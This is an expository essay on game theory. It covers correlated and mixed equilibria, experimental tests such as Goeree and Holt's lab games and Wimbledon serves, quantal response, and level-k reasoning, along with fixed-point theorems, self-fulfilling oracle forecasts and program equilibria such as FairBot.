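These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing nothing about each other. But being rational doesn't give players a common prior or knowledge of what the others believe. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how a player might get such knowledge. In their example, a car buyer may know what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and so know how he expects her to bargain. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example.

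### Two rational players who miss each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses a game in which Ann and Bob each get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that they have agreed to meet at café A or café B, but their memories are unreliable. Before either tries to remember, both accept these probabilities:

| | Bob remembers A | Bob remembers B |
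|---|---|---|
| **Ann remembers A** | 40% | 10% |
| **Ann remembers B** | 10% | 40% |

Suppose each goes to the café they remember. If Ann remembers A, she gives probability 0.8 to Bob remembering A too, so her expected payoff is 0.8 from going to A and 0.2 from going to B. The same reasoning applies to Bob and to the other café, so both are rational whatever they remember. They still go to different cafés one time in five and get nothing, even though their payoffs, rationality and the table can all be common knowledge.

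Ann and Bob don't know each other's beliefs. When Ann remembers A, she can't tell whether Bob expects her at A or at B. If she knew he expected her at B, she would infer that he was going there and go there too. A shared reflective oracle would prevent the mistake by selecting one equilibrium for both of them.

Aumann proved in 1987 that, in general, if players have a common prior and are rational in every situation they consider possible, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. Ann's and Bob's memories serve as the mediator's private recommendations. The café outcome is one of many correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.

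Without a common prior, Ann and Bob could miss each other every time. Ann might go to A, certain that Bob will be there, while Bob goes to B, certain that Ann will be there. Both choices are *rationalizable*, meaning that each is a best reply to some belief consistent with everyone's rationality.

### Why an indifferent player would mix

In the uneven version of Matching Pennies, two players who meet Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions must hold the equilibrium beliefs. Row believes Column will play heads with probability $1/4$, and Column believes Row will play heads with probability $1/2$. These beliefs make both players indifferent between heads and tails, so either could rationally play heads every time. We would need a further reason to expect their actions to follow the equilibrium probabilities.

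One answer is that players randomise deliberately to keep their opponents from predicting them. This is persuasive in zero-sum games, where equilibrium strategies are also the safest ones. In the uneven game, each player's safest strategy uses the other player's equilibrium probabilities, so a cautious player has a reason to randomise, but not in the equilibrium proportions. If Column is sure that Row will toss a fair coin, Column gains nothing by being unpredictable.

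Aumann and Brandenburger instead treat a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty, much like Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs. Column picks a face, and $1/4$ is the probability that Row gives to heads. Nobody has to randomise, so we don't need to explain why anyone would. But Column has no reason to prefer either face, so Row can't work out from Column's payoffs why the right belief is $1/4$. And since beliefs need not match behaviour, the equilibrium no longer predicts how often people play heads.

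John Harsanyi gave a third answer in 1973, now called *purification*. A player's real payoffs vary slightly with mood and circumstance, in ways only that player can observe. The player almost always strictly prefers one action, but the choice looks random to an opponent who can't see the variation.

To try this on the uneven game, give Row an extra payoff of $\varepsilon s$ for playing heads and Column an extra $\varepsilon t$. Chance draws $s$ and $t$ independently and uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and each player sees only their own number. Row prefers heads if $3q + \varepsilon s > 1-q$, and Column prefers heads if $1-p+\varepsilon t > p$. So they play heads when

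$$s>\frac{1-4q}{\varepsilon},\qquad t>\frac{2p-1}{\varepsilon}.$$

A uniform draw between $-1$ and 1 exceeds a cutoff $c$ in that range with probability $(1-c)/2$. The probabilities of heads must therefore satisfy

$$p=\frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{1-4q}{\varepsilon}\Bigr),\qquad q=\frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{2p-1}{\varepsilon}\Bigr),$$

and solving these two equations gives

$$p=\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(2+\varepsilon^2)},\qquad q=\frac14+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4(2+\varepsilon^2)}.$$

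With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Row plays heads whenever $s$ is above about $-0.05$, and Column plays heads whenever $t$ is above about 0.5. Neither player randomizes, but because $s$ and $t$ vary, Row plays heads with probability 0.525 and Column with probability 0.251. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.25001. As the disturbances shrink, the probabilities approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every equilibrium can be approximated in this way.

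This explains why players who are nearly indifferent would choose in the right proportions, but only if their beliefs are already right. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and Row mistakenly expects Column to play heads with probability 0.3. Row's cutoff is then $-2$, so Row plays heads for every value of $s$. Beliefs have to be more accurate when the disturbances are smaller.

In repeated play, the random disturbances must also be new in each round. If $t$ stayed at 0.8, Column would keep playing heads and Row would soon notice. In Foster and Young's model, payoffs are randomly disturbed only once, and the players fail to learn to predict each other.

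### One payoff changed

By the indifference principle, changing Row's payoffs should change Column's behaviour but not Row's. Goeree and Holt, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), tested this with economics students at the University of Virginia, who played for money. The students had played other games before, but played each version of Matching Pennies only once, in 25 randomly matched pairs.

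Row chose Top or Bottom while Column chose Left or Right. In the symmetric version, Row got 80 cents and Column got 40 if they chose Top and Left or Bottom and Right. Otherwise, Row got 40 cents and Column got 80. Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's payoff for Top and Left, first to 320 cents and then to 44.

| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Rows choosing Top | In equilibrium | Columns choosing Left | In equilibrium |
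|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 cents** | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| **320 cents** | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| **44 cents** | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

The column players were close to equilibrium in all three versions, but the row players missed it by more than 40 percentage points in the two asymmetric ones. Goeree and Holt conclude that the mixed-strategy prediction "seems to work only by coincidence", when the payoffs are symmetric.

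Most of the Rows chose the action that earned more on average against the actual Columns. In the 320-cent version that was Top, which earned 85 cents to Bottom's 74. In the 44-cent version it was Bottom, by 48 cents to 43, and nearly all the Rows chose it. Most of the Columns also chose their better action. The 16% who chose Left in the 320-cent version gave up about 37 cents on average, but if they had not chosen Left, Top would have earned the Rows less than Bottom. Play was therefore far from an equilibrium even though most players on each side were choosing a best reply to how the other side actually played.

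The students played only once and couldn't learn from experience, so these results don't test whether play converges to equilibrium. Some of the effect persists when the game is repeated. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a similar game, in which row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

People's choices can also differ from the equilibrium when it is in pure strategies. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim also pays the other a penalty $R$. If $R$ is more than 1 cent, each player gains by undercutting the other by a cent, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. In an experiment with students, close to 80% claimed 180 when $R$ was 180 cents. When $R$ was 5 cents, about the same share claimed 300, although the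 equilibrium was the same.

When a game has many equilibria, payoffs can affect which one people play in ways the definition of equilibrium doesn't capture. Goeree and Holt had pairs of students choose effort levels between 110 and 170. Each player received the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. Any common effort is an equilibrium as long as this cost is less than 1. Most students chose efforts at or near the top of the range when the cost was 0.1, and at or near the bottom when it was 0.9.

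### Serving at Wimbledon

Professional athletes have more practice at being unpredictable and a stronger incentive. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), studied first serves in ten major tennis matches between top male players. In their model, the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver guesses the direction, and the server is more likely to win the point if the guess is wrong.

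Nobody can observe the receiver's guesses or the exact payoffs, so we can't calculate the equilibrium probabilities. But by the indifference principle, a server who uses both directions in equilibrium must win equally often with each. Walker and Wooders tested this separately for each server and each side of the court, which gave 40 cases. Win rates differed significantly at the 5% level in only one case, while chance alone would produce about two. They applied the same test to an experiment by Barry O'Neill in which 50 people played a card game with a mixed equilibrium, and rejected equal win rates for ten of the players.

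Equilibrium also requires each serve to be independent of the earlier ones. The tennis players met this condition less well, because they switched direction too often. People who try to produce random sequences usually make the same mistake.

A sample of ten matches is small enough to hide real differences. In the example that Walker and Wooders use to check their test, receivers should guess left two-thirds of the time. If they guessed left only half the time, the test would detect it with probability 0.58. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, therefore developed a more powerful test and applied it to nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the theory closely. Women's fitted less well, but the misfit came from matches in which the receiver ranked in the lower half. This makes sense because the receiver's guesses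 make the server's two directions equally good. Both men's and women's serve directions depended on their earlier serves.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by examining each stage of a service game. They added serves aimed at the receiver's body, and let the chance of winning depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves. A server's overall win rates for left and right serves can be equal even if left is better at some scores and right at others. For most of the elite players they studied, win rates differed by direction at one or more stages. In their model, the dependence between serves need not be a mistake, since hitting to the same place twice may affect how well the server or the receiver performs.

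Anderson and colleagues estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions. Small gains on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of half. But the calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't change how he receives. The improved strategy always serves in the same direction in the same situation, so a receiver would eventually adapt to it, as they acknowledge. The estimates are evidence that servers miss opportunities, but they don't show that servers could keep these gains.

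Results from tennis also don't show what happens in games like the uneven one. In tennis, every point one player wins is a point the other loses, so a server who only wants to avoid being exploited has a reason to use the equilibrium mixture. Row and Column don't have that reason.

### Equilibrium with mistakes

The students in Goeree and Holt's experiments responded to the sizes of payoff differences, whereas a best reply depends only on which action pays more. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, takes the sizes into account. Players still know the probabilities with which the others act, but they make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, the *logit* version, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

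$$x_i(a)=\frac{\exp\bigl(u_i(a,x_{-i})/\mu\bigr)}{\sum_b \exp\bigl(u_i(b,x_{-i})/\mu\bigr)}.$$

The number $\mu > 0$ measures how noisy the choices are. If $\mu$ is very large, all actions are almost equally likely, and if it is close to zero, the player nearly always picks the best one. A profile is a *logit equilibrium* if it satisfies this equation for every player and action.

Existence follows from Brouwer's theorem. The right side of the equation maps each profile to a profile, since its values are positive and add up to 1 for each player. This map is continuous because expected payoffs and the exponential function are continuous and the denominator is never zero. It therefore has a fixed point, which is a logit equilibrium by definition. Kakutani's theorem isn't necessary because players' responses no longer jump when they are indifferent.

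This argument also proves Nash's theorem. Take a sequence of values of $\mu$ tending to zero, and a logit equilibrium for each. By compactness, some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile $x$. Suppose an action's expected payoff at $x$ is below that of the best action by $\delta > 0$. Far enough along the subsequence, the gap is at least $\delta/2$, so the action's probability is at most $e^{-\delta/(2\mu)}$, which tends to zero. The players therefore use only best replies at $x$, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

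In the uneven game, the logit equation gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{4q-1}{\mu},\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1-2p}{\mu}.$$

At $\mu = 0.1$ the solution is $p \approx 0.55$ and $q \approx 0.26$, and at $\mu = 0.5$ it is $p \approx 0.67$ and $q \approx 0.34$. Row's large prize now makes Row more likely to play heads, as intuition suggests. Harsanyi's private disturbances can also produce the logit formula if they follow a particular distribution. Harsanyi let the disturbances shrink to zero, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium they keep their size.

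The logit equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of Goeree and Holt's results but not their size. With $\mu = 20$ cents, it predicts that 82% of Rows will choose Top in the 320-cent version and 36% in the 44-cent version. The actual shares were 96% and 8%. Other values of $\mu$ don't help much, because the predicted share never rises above about 85% in the 320-cent version or falls below about 34% in the 44-cent version. The fit is better when people have had time to learn. Goeree and Holt report that claims in the last five rounds of a repeated traveler's dilemma were close to a logit equilibrium. For games that people play only once, they propose a model in which each further step of reasoning about the other player is noisier than the last. This model allows players' beliefs to be wrong, which a quantal response equilibrium doesn't.

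A common criticism is that researchers estimate $\mu$ from the data they want to explain. As $\mu$ tends to zero, the model's prediction gets arbitrarily close to some Nash equilibrium. If a game has only one equilibrium, the best-fitting $\mu$ can't do worse than Nash's prediction, so a better fit is weak evidence for the model. A stronger test would estimate $\mu$ in one game and predict behaviour in another. But Goeree and Holt expect $\mu$ to differ between games of different complexity, and suggest using the estimate to measure how complex a game is. That may be useful for describing results, but it doesn't give us a value of $\mu$ for a new kind of game. The value also depends on the units of payoff, so a $\mu$ of 20 in cents becomes 0.2 in dollars.

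Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a more serious problem in 2008. If the disturbances can have any distribution, a quantal response equilibrium can match any choice frequencies in any single game, so choice frequencies from one game cannot refute the theory. The logit version is much less flexible. For example, no value of $\mu$ reproduces the 96% of Rows who chose Top.

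## Modelling other agents without Brouwer or Kakutani

The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani show that agents who choose independently can all forecast one another correctly and still reply optimally to their forecasts. A model can often do without these theorems if it lets some agents be wrong, lets agents' choices be correlated, or restricts how agents react to one another.

### Stopping the regress at a fixed depth

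One way to avoid circular predictions is to rank agents by how many steps they reason. In *level-k* models, which economists use to explain behaviour in experiments, a level-0 player follows a simple rule such as tossing a fair coin. A level-1 player plays a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. No prediction depends on itself, so we don't need a fixed-point theorem to show that the predictions exist.

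In the uneven game, a level-1 Row expects Column to choose as if by flipping a fair coin, and plays heads. A level-2 Column predicts this and plays tails. A level-3 Row then plays tails, a level-4 Column plays heads, and a level-5 Row plays heads again. Higher levels repeat this cycle. A player can rely on their prediction only if the opponent is exactly one level below them, which can't be true for both players.

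*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), by Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi, applies the same idea to agents that act over many periods. The agents can't observe the state of the world directly, so each keeps a probability distribution over possible states and updates it after each observation. In an *interactive partially observable Markov decision process* (interactive POMDP), the state also includes models of the other agents and their beliefs. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-$l$ agent also has beliefs about other agents and assumes their levels are at most $l-1$.

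Their example has two doors, one hiding a tiger (worth −100) and the other a prize (worth 10). On each turn, an agent can open a door or listen (worth −1), and a listening agent hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random. An agent planning one turn ahead opens a door if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. If it assumes the other agent opens a door at random on one turn in five, two growls from the same side make it 95% sure. An agent one level higher can work this out, so it can predict when the other agent is likely to open a door, which would make earlier growls useless.

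Once the lower level fixes how the others behave, each agent has an ordinary planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solve it using the *contraction mapping theorem*. Suppose a map multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. Under a mild condition on the space, the map has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point. Here the map updates estimates of each belief's value by looking one turn further ahead, and the factor is the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and payoffs of at most 1, 66 repetitions bring the error down to 0.01. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that a fixed point is unique or provide a method like this for finding it.

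Finite nesting also avoids having to choose among several equilibria, and an agent has a best reply even when it expects others not to play an equilibrium. But an agent that considers $M$ models at each of $l$ levels has to solve about $M^l$ planning problems, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent with a simpler model in which everyone can see the state, and the time for that prediction grows only linearly with depth.

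A more basic limitation is that an agent never models another agent as reasoning at its own level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call their agents "always only boundedly optimal", since they may fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply. If two identical level-3 agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is at level 2 or lower.

### Eliminating actions that are never best

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently studied what players can conclude from each other's rationality alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this approach with *equilibrium refinement*, which adds conditions to Nash equilibrium to get a more convincing solution.

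The *rationalizable* actions in a finite game are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. The process ends because the game is finite, and it leaves each player at least one action because every belief about the others' remaining actions has a best reply. This proves that rationalizable actions exist without using a fixed-point theorem.

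The procedure can rule out all but one strategy. In the traveler's dilemma with a penalty of 5 cents, a claim of 300 cents is never a best reply, so we delete it. The highest remaining claim is then 299, which we delete for the same reason. After 120 rounds only 180 remains, although most students in the experiment claimed 300.

In both the even and uneven versions of Matching Pennies, the procedure deletes no actions. Row's best reply is to match the face Column plays, and Column's best reply is to play the opposite face to Row's, so heads and tails are each a best reply to some action for both players. Rationalizability therefore permits every combination of actions. It requires each player to have a reasonable belief, but the belief needn't be correct.

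### Correlated choices in Chicken

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and recommends each player's action to them privately, and nobody gains by disobeying. This can help the players, as in a version of Chicken.

| | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability $r$, swerving has expected payoff $6r + 2(1-r)$ and going straight has expected payoff $7r$. These are equal at $r = 2/3$, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves with probability $2/3$. Each then averages $14/3$, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

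Suppose a mediator picks one of the three combinations without a crash, each with probability $1/3$, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver who hears "straight" knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth 4 on average and going straight 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages $(6+2+7)/3 = 5$.

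No lottery over the Nash equilibria gives both drivers 5, because the drivers' payoffs in any equilibrium add up to at most $28/3$. The mediator can do better by choosing "both swerve" half the time and each of the other two combinations a quarter of the time. Each driver then averages 5.25, and a driver who hears "swerve" is indifferent between swerving and going straight.

To state the general condition, let $z(s)$ be the probability that the mediator draws combination $s$. Obeying is optimal if, for every player $i$ and every two actions $a$ and $b$,

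$$\sum_{s_{-i}} z(a,s_{-i})\bigl[u_i(a,s_{-i})-u_i(b,s_{-i})\bigr]\ge 0.$$

These inequalities are linear in $z$, so the correlated equilibria form a convex set. For the uneven game, write $z_{HT}$ for the probability that Row plays heads and Column plays tails, and so on. The four inequalities then form a chain:

$$z_{HT}\ge z_{TT}\ge 3z_{TH}\ge 3z_{HH}\ge z_{HT}.$$

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, $z_{HT}$ and $z_{TT}$ are $3/8$, and $z_{TH}$ and $z_{HH}$ are $1/8$. Row and Column produce these probabilities when they independently play heads with probabilities $1/2$ and $1/4$, respectively. The game's only correlated equilibrium is therefore its Nash equilibrium, and we have found it by solving inequalities.

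*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* points out that the players usually need an impartial mediator to run the lottery. In Chicken, the mediator must keep each driver's instruction secret from the other, because a driver who learned that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

### An existence proof from linear duality

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations, so Nash's theorem already proves that correlated equilibria exist. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gives a direct proof from linear duality, which also implies the minimax theorem. Von Stengel's *Correlated Equilibria* presents this proof as a zero-sum game between a mediator and an adversary.

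The mediator picks a combination of actions. The adversary picks a player and a switch, such as "play $b$ when told to play $a$". If the mediator's combination tells that player to play $a$, the adversary pays the mediator whatever the player would lose by playing $b$ instead. The payment is negative if the player would gain, and zero if the switch doesn't apply. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over combinations that guarantees the mediator at least 0 on average. By the minimax theorem, one exists if the mediator can get at least 0 on average against any mixture of switches it knows in advance.

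So take any such mixture, and let $y(a,b)$ be the weight it gives to one player's switch from $a$ to $b$. The mediator chooses probabilities $x$ for that player's actions so that, for every action $a$,

$$x(a)\sum_b y(a,b)=\sum_c x(c)\,y(c,a).$$

The left side is the rate at which the switches move probability away from $a$, and the right side is the rate at which they move it to $a$. For example, if the switch from swerving to going straight has three times the weight of the reverse switch, the mediator tells the player to swerve with probability $1/4$. The switches then leave the player's probabilities unchanged. If the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently in this way, the switches don't change anyone's payoff on average, and the mediator gets 0.

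The probabilities $x$ are also a fixed point, but the map is linear, so linear algebra is enough to prove that they exist. They depend on the adversary's mixture and need not be an equilibrium. The minimax theorem shows that a single distribution works against every mixture.

*Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina 2024) gives a shorter proof for *coarse* correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. If the adversary proposes that a player switch to an action drawn from some distribution, the mediator draws the player's recommendation from the same distribution, so the switch doesn't change the player's expected payoff.

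In 2008 Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden turned Hart and Schmeidler's proof into an algorithm. It searches for a mixture of switches that beats every choice by the mediator. No such mixture exists, but the search collects enough of the mediator's replies to build a correlated equilibrium. The algorithm runs in polynomial time even for many games that have too many players for all the payoffs to be listed, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players.

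Hart and Schmeidler also extended their result to certain infinite games, including some without a Nash equilibrium. However, the infinite game described earlier with separately continuous payoffs has no correlated equilibrium either.

### Learning from regret

Players can approach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator if they play repeatedly. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, propose a rule called *regret-matching*. Suppose a driver went straight yesterday. The driver works out how much higher their average payoff would be if they had swerved on every past day they went straight. If the difference is positive, it is the driver's regret, and the driver swerves today with a probability proportional to it. If the difference is not positive, the driver goes straight again.

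If all players follow this rule, then with probability 1 the frequencies of the combinations of actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs and what everyone has done so far. In the uneven game the set is a single point, so the frequencies converge to $1/8$ and $3/8$, whereas repeating Nash's map moves the players away from equilibrium. In Chicken the set contains many points, and the frequencies may keep moving instead of settling on one.

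Hart and Mas-Colell don't expect such simple rules to lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. All the players see the same history, which can correlate their choices as a mediator would. The set of Nash equilibria is also more complicated than the set of correlated equilibria.

Logical induction is a learning method that still relies on Brouwer's theorem, as *Bounded Oracle Induction* points out. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders who bet on them. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues, with qualifications, that such predictors reach correlated equilibria when they play each other.

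### An oracle with correlated answers

Jessica Taylor's *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* applies the same idea to oracles. The set of ordinary reflective oracles is not convex, because if a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above $1/2$, and then returns the answer, the oracle can answer 1 only with probability 0, $1/2$ or 1. Taylor considers an oracle that draws a table of answers at random, so that answers to different questions can be correlated. Each answer must be correct about the distribution of tables that contain it. Such oracles form a convex set, and if agents use one to find their best actions, the possible distributions of their joint actions are exactly the correlated equilibria of their game.

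Taylor's existence proof still uses Kakutani's theorem. It works by finding a distribution in which the answers are independent, much as we can prove that correlated equilibria exist by finding a Nash equilibrium.

However, the fixed-point theorem seems avoidable here. Taylor considers only finitely many programs, all of which halt, and no question may depend on its own answer, which excludes the liar program. If we treat each question as a player who chooses an answer, the conditions on the oracle are the linear inequalities for a correlated equilibrium of a finite game, so Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof applies. Taylor conjectures that a reduction to correlated equilibrium may also give a polynomial-time method for finding approximate answers.

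### Maps that preserve an order

Alfred Tarski's 1955 fixed-point theorem requires neither continuity nor convexity. A *complete lattice* is an ordered set in which every subset has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The interval $[0,1]$ is a complete lattice, and so is the collection of all subsets of a set, ordered by inclusion. A map $f$ is *monotone* if $x \le y$ implies $f(x) \le f(y)$. Tarski proved that every monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point.

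To prove this, let $z$ be the greatest lower bound of all elements $x$ with $f(x) \le x$. For each such $x$ we have $z \le x$, so $f(z) \le f(x) \le x$. Hence $f(z)$ is also a lower bound, which gives $f(z) \le z$. Applying $f$ to both sides gives $f(f(z)) \le f(z)$, so $f(z)$ is one of the elements $x$ and $z \le f(z)$. Hence $f(z) = z$. Every fixed point is one of the elements $x$, so $z$ is the smallest fixed point. The argument for the largest is the same with the order reversed.

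On an interval, a monotone function can jump up but not down. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

In a *supermodular* game, each player has more to gain from a higher action when the others choose higher actions, so the best replies are monotone and the theorem gives a pure equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's effort game, for example, matching the other player's effort is a best reply. Both players choose 110 in the smallest equilibrium and 170 in the largest. Chicken is also supermodular if we rank "straight" above "swerve" for one driver and below it for the other, and its two pure equilibria are then the smallest and the largest. No ranking makes Matching Pennies supermodular, because the theorem would then give it a pure equilibrium, and it has none.

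### Forecasting a set of probabilities

Heitzig uses Tarski's theorem to deal with forecasts that influence what they predict. The oracle announces a set $C$ of probabilities instead of a single one. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event after that announcement, and $f(\varnothing)$ its probability if the oracle declines to answer. People who read $C$ may narrow it down and act on any part of it. Heitzig therefore calls $C$ *strongly self-consistent* if

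$$C=\{f(C') : C'\subseteq C\},$$

so that $C$ contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on some part of it. A larger set has more subsets, so the right side is a monotone function of $C$. By Tarski's theorem there is a smallest set that satisfies the equation, and Heitzig proposes that the oracle report it.

Consider again the event that happens exactly when its announced probability is below $1/2$. Suppose it also happens if there is no forecast, and that after any set of forecasts it either certainly happens or certainly doesn't. The smallest self-consistent set must contain $f(\varnothing) = 1$ and therefore also $f(\{1\}) = 0$, but nothing else. The oracle reports $\{0,1\}$, which is correct without randomising but leaves open whether the event will happen.

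The main purpose of the proposal is to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers, such as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in the startup example. Heitzig's rule permits only one answer, and the designers fix the rule in advance. The answer can still influence the founder, which Heitzig considers acceptable because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. If the forecast does not influence the event, the set contains a single probability, like an ordinary forecast.

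This method gives less precise forecasts. In Heitzig's version of the example, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4 if there is no forecast, and ambiguous forecasts pull the probability back towards 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set is then the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.4 lead down towards 0.1. A variant of the rule includes every correct single forecast, but its answer runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

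Restricting the answers to intervals removes the scattered points. Suppose also that raising a single forecast never makes success less likely, and that the reaction to a range of forecasts always lies within the range of reactions to its members. The answer is then the interval between the probability without a forecast and the value that repeatedly correcting the forecast would reach. In the startup example, that would be from 0.1 to 0.4.

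The designers still have to choose between these variants, and the oracle has to estimate how people would react to every set it might announce. Only the set it announces is ever tested, so an oracle could still steer the answer by distorting those estimates. Heitzig lists how to estimate these reactions as an open problem.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Each then gets 0.6 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0.2, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The programs only compare text, so neither has to predict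 the other. But any difference between them, even an extra comment, makes both defect.

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) avoided this fragility with programs that search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their code differs, although each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. To see why, let $P$ be the statement that both cooperate. If $P$ has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes $P$ true. The proof system can check this argument, so it proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". By *Löb's theorem*, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself. So $P$ has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

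In the idealised version, the search covers all possible proofs, which no real program could finish, but a large enough limit on proof length also works. A fixed-point theorem from logic shows that if each program's action depends on the others' actions only through what is provable about them, there is exactly one outcome. The theorem doesn't involve continuity or probabilities.

A unique outcome need not be good for both players. In the uneven game, suppose Row plays heads if it finds a proof that Column plays heads, and Column plays heads if it finds a proof that Row plays tails. Otherwise, each plays tails. If there were a proof that Row plays tails, Column would find it and play heads. Row would then find a proof that Column plays heads and play heads too, so the first proof would have proved a falsehood. A proof that Column plays heads would lead to the same contradiction. So if the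 system proves no falsehoods, neither program finds a proof, and Column loses because both play tails.

Deterministic programs that halt on every input can't form a program equilibrium in this game. The losing player can submit a new program that runs the opponent's program on the new code and then plays the winning face.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a program that can cooperate by simulating its opponent without entering an endless loop. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Each layer of simulation ends the chain with probability $\varepsilon$, so two such programs halt with probability 1, after an average of 100 layers if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The last layer cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate. Against an opponent that always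 defects, the program cooperates only with probability $\varepsilon$. With the payoffs above, always cooperating is the best reply to this program if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/3$.

If the other program cooperates with probability $c$, this one cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$. When both use the same program, $c = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$, and the only solution is $c = 1$. Without the random stop, the equation would be $c = c$, and every probability would solve it. The random stop makes the map a contraction, since each layer multiplies differences between probabilities by $1-\varepsilon$.

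The same method works in the uneven game. Each program plays heads with probability 0.01. Otherwise, Row's program simulates Column's and plays the same face, while Column's simulates Row's and plays the opposite one. Both programs halt, and each plays heads with probability close to $1/2$. The pair is an approximate program equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing programs. If Row submits a program that plays heads with probability $p$, Column's program simulates it and plays heads with probability close to $1-p$, so Row averages about $4p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. These probabilities aren't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because Row would prefer heads if Column's probability stayed at $1/2$. Row averages about 1, compared with $3/4$ in the Nash equilibrium, and Column still averages about $1/2$.
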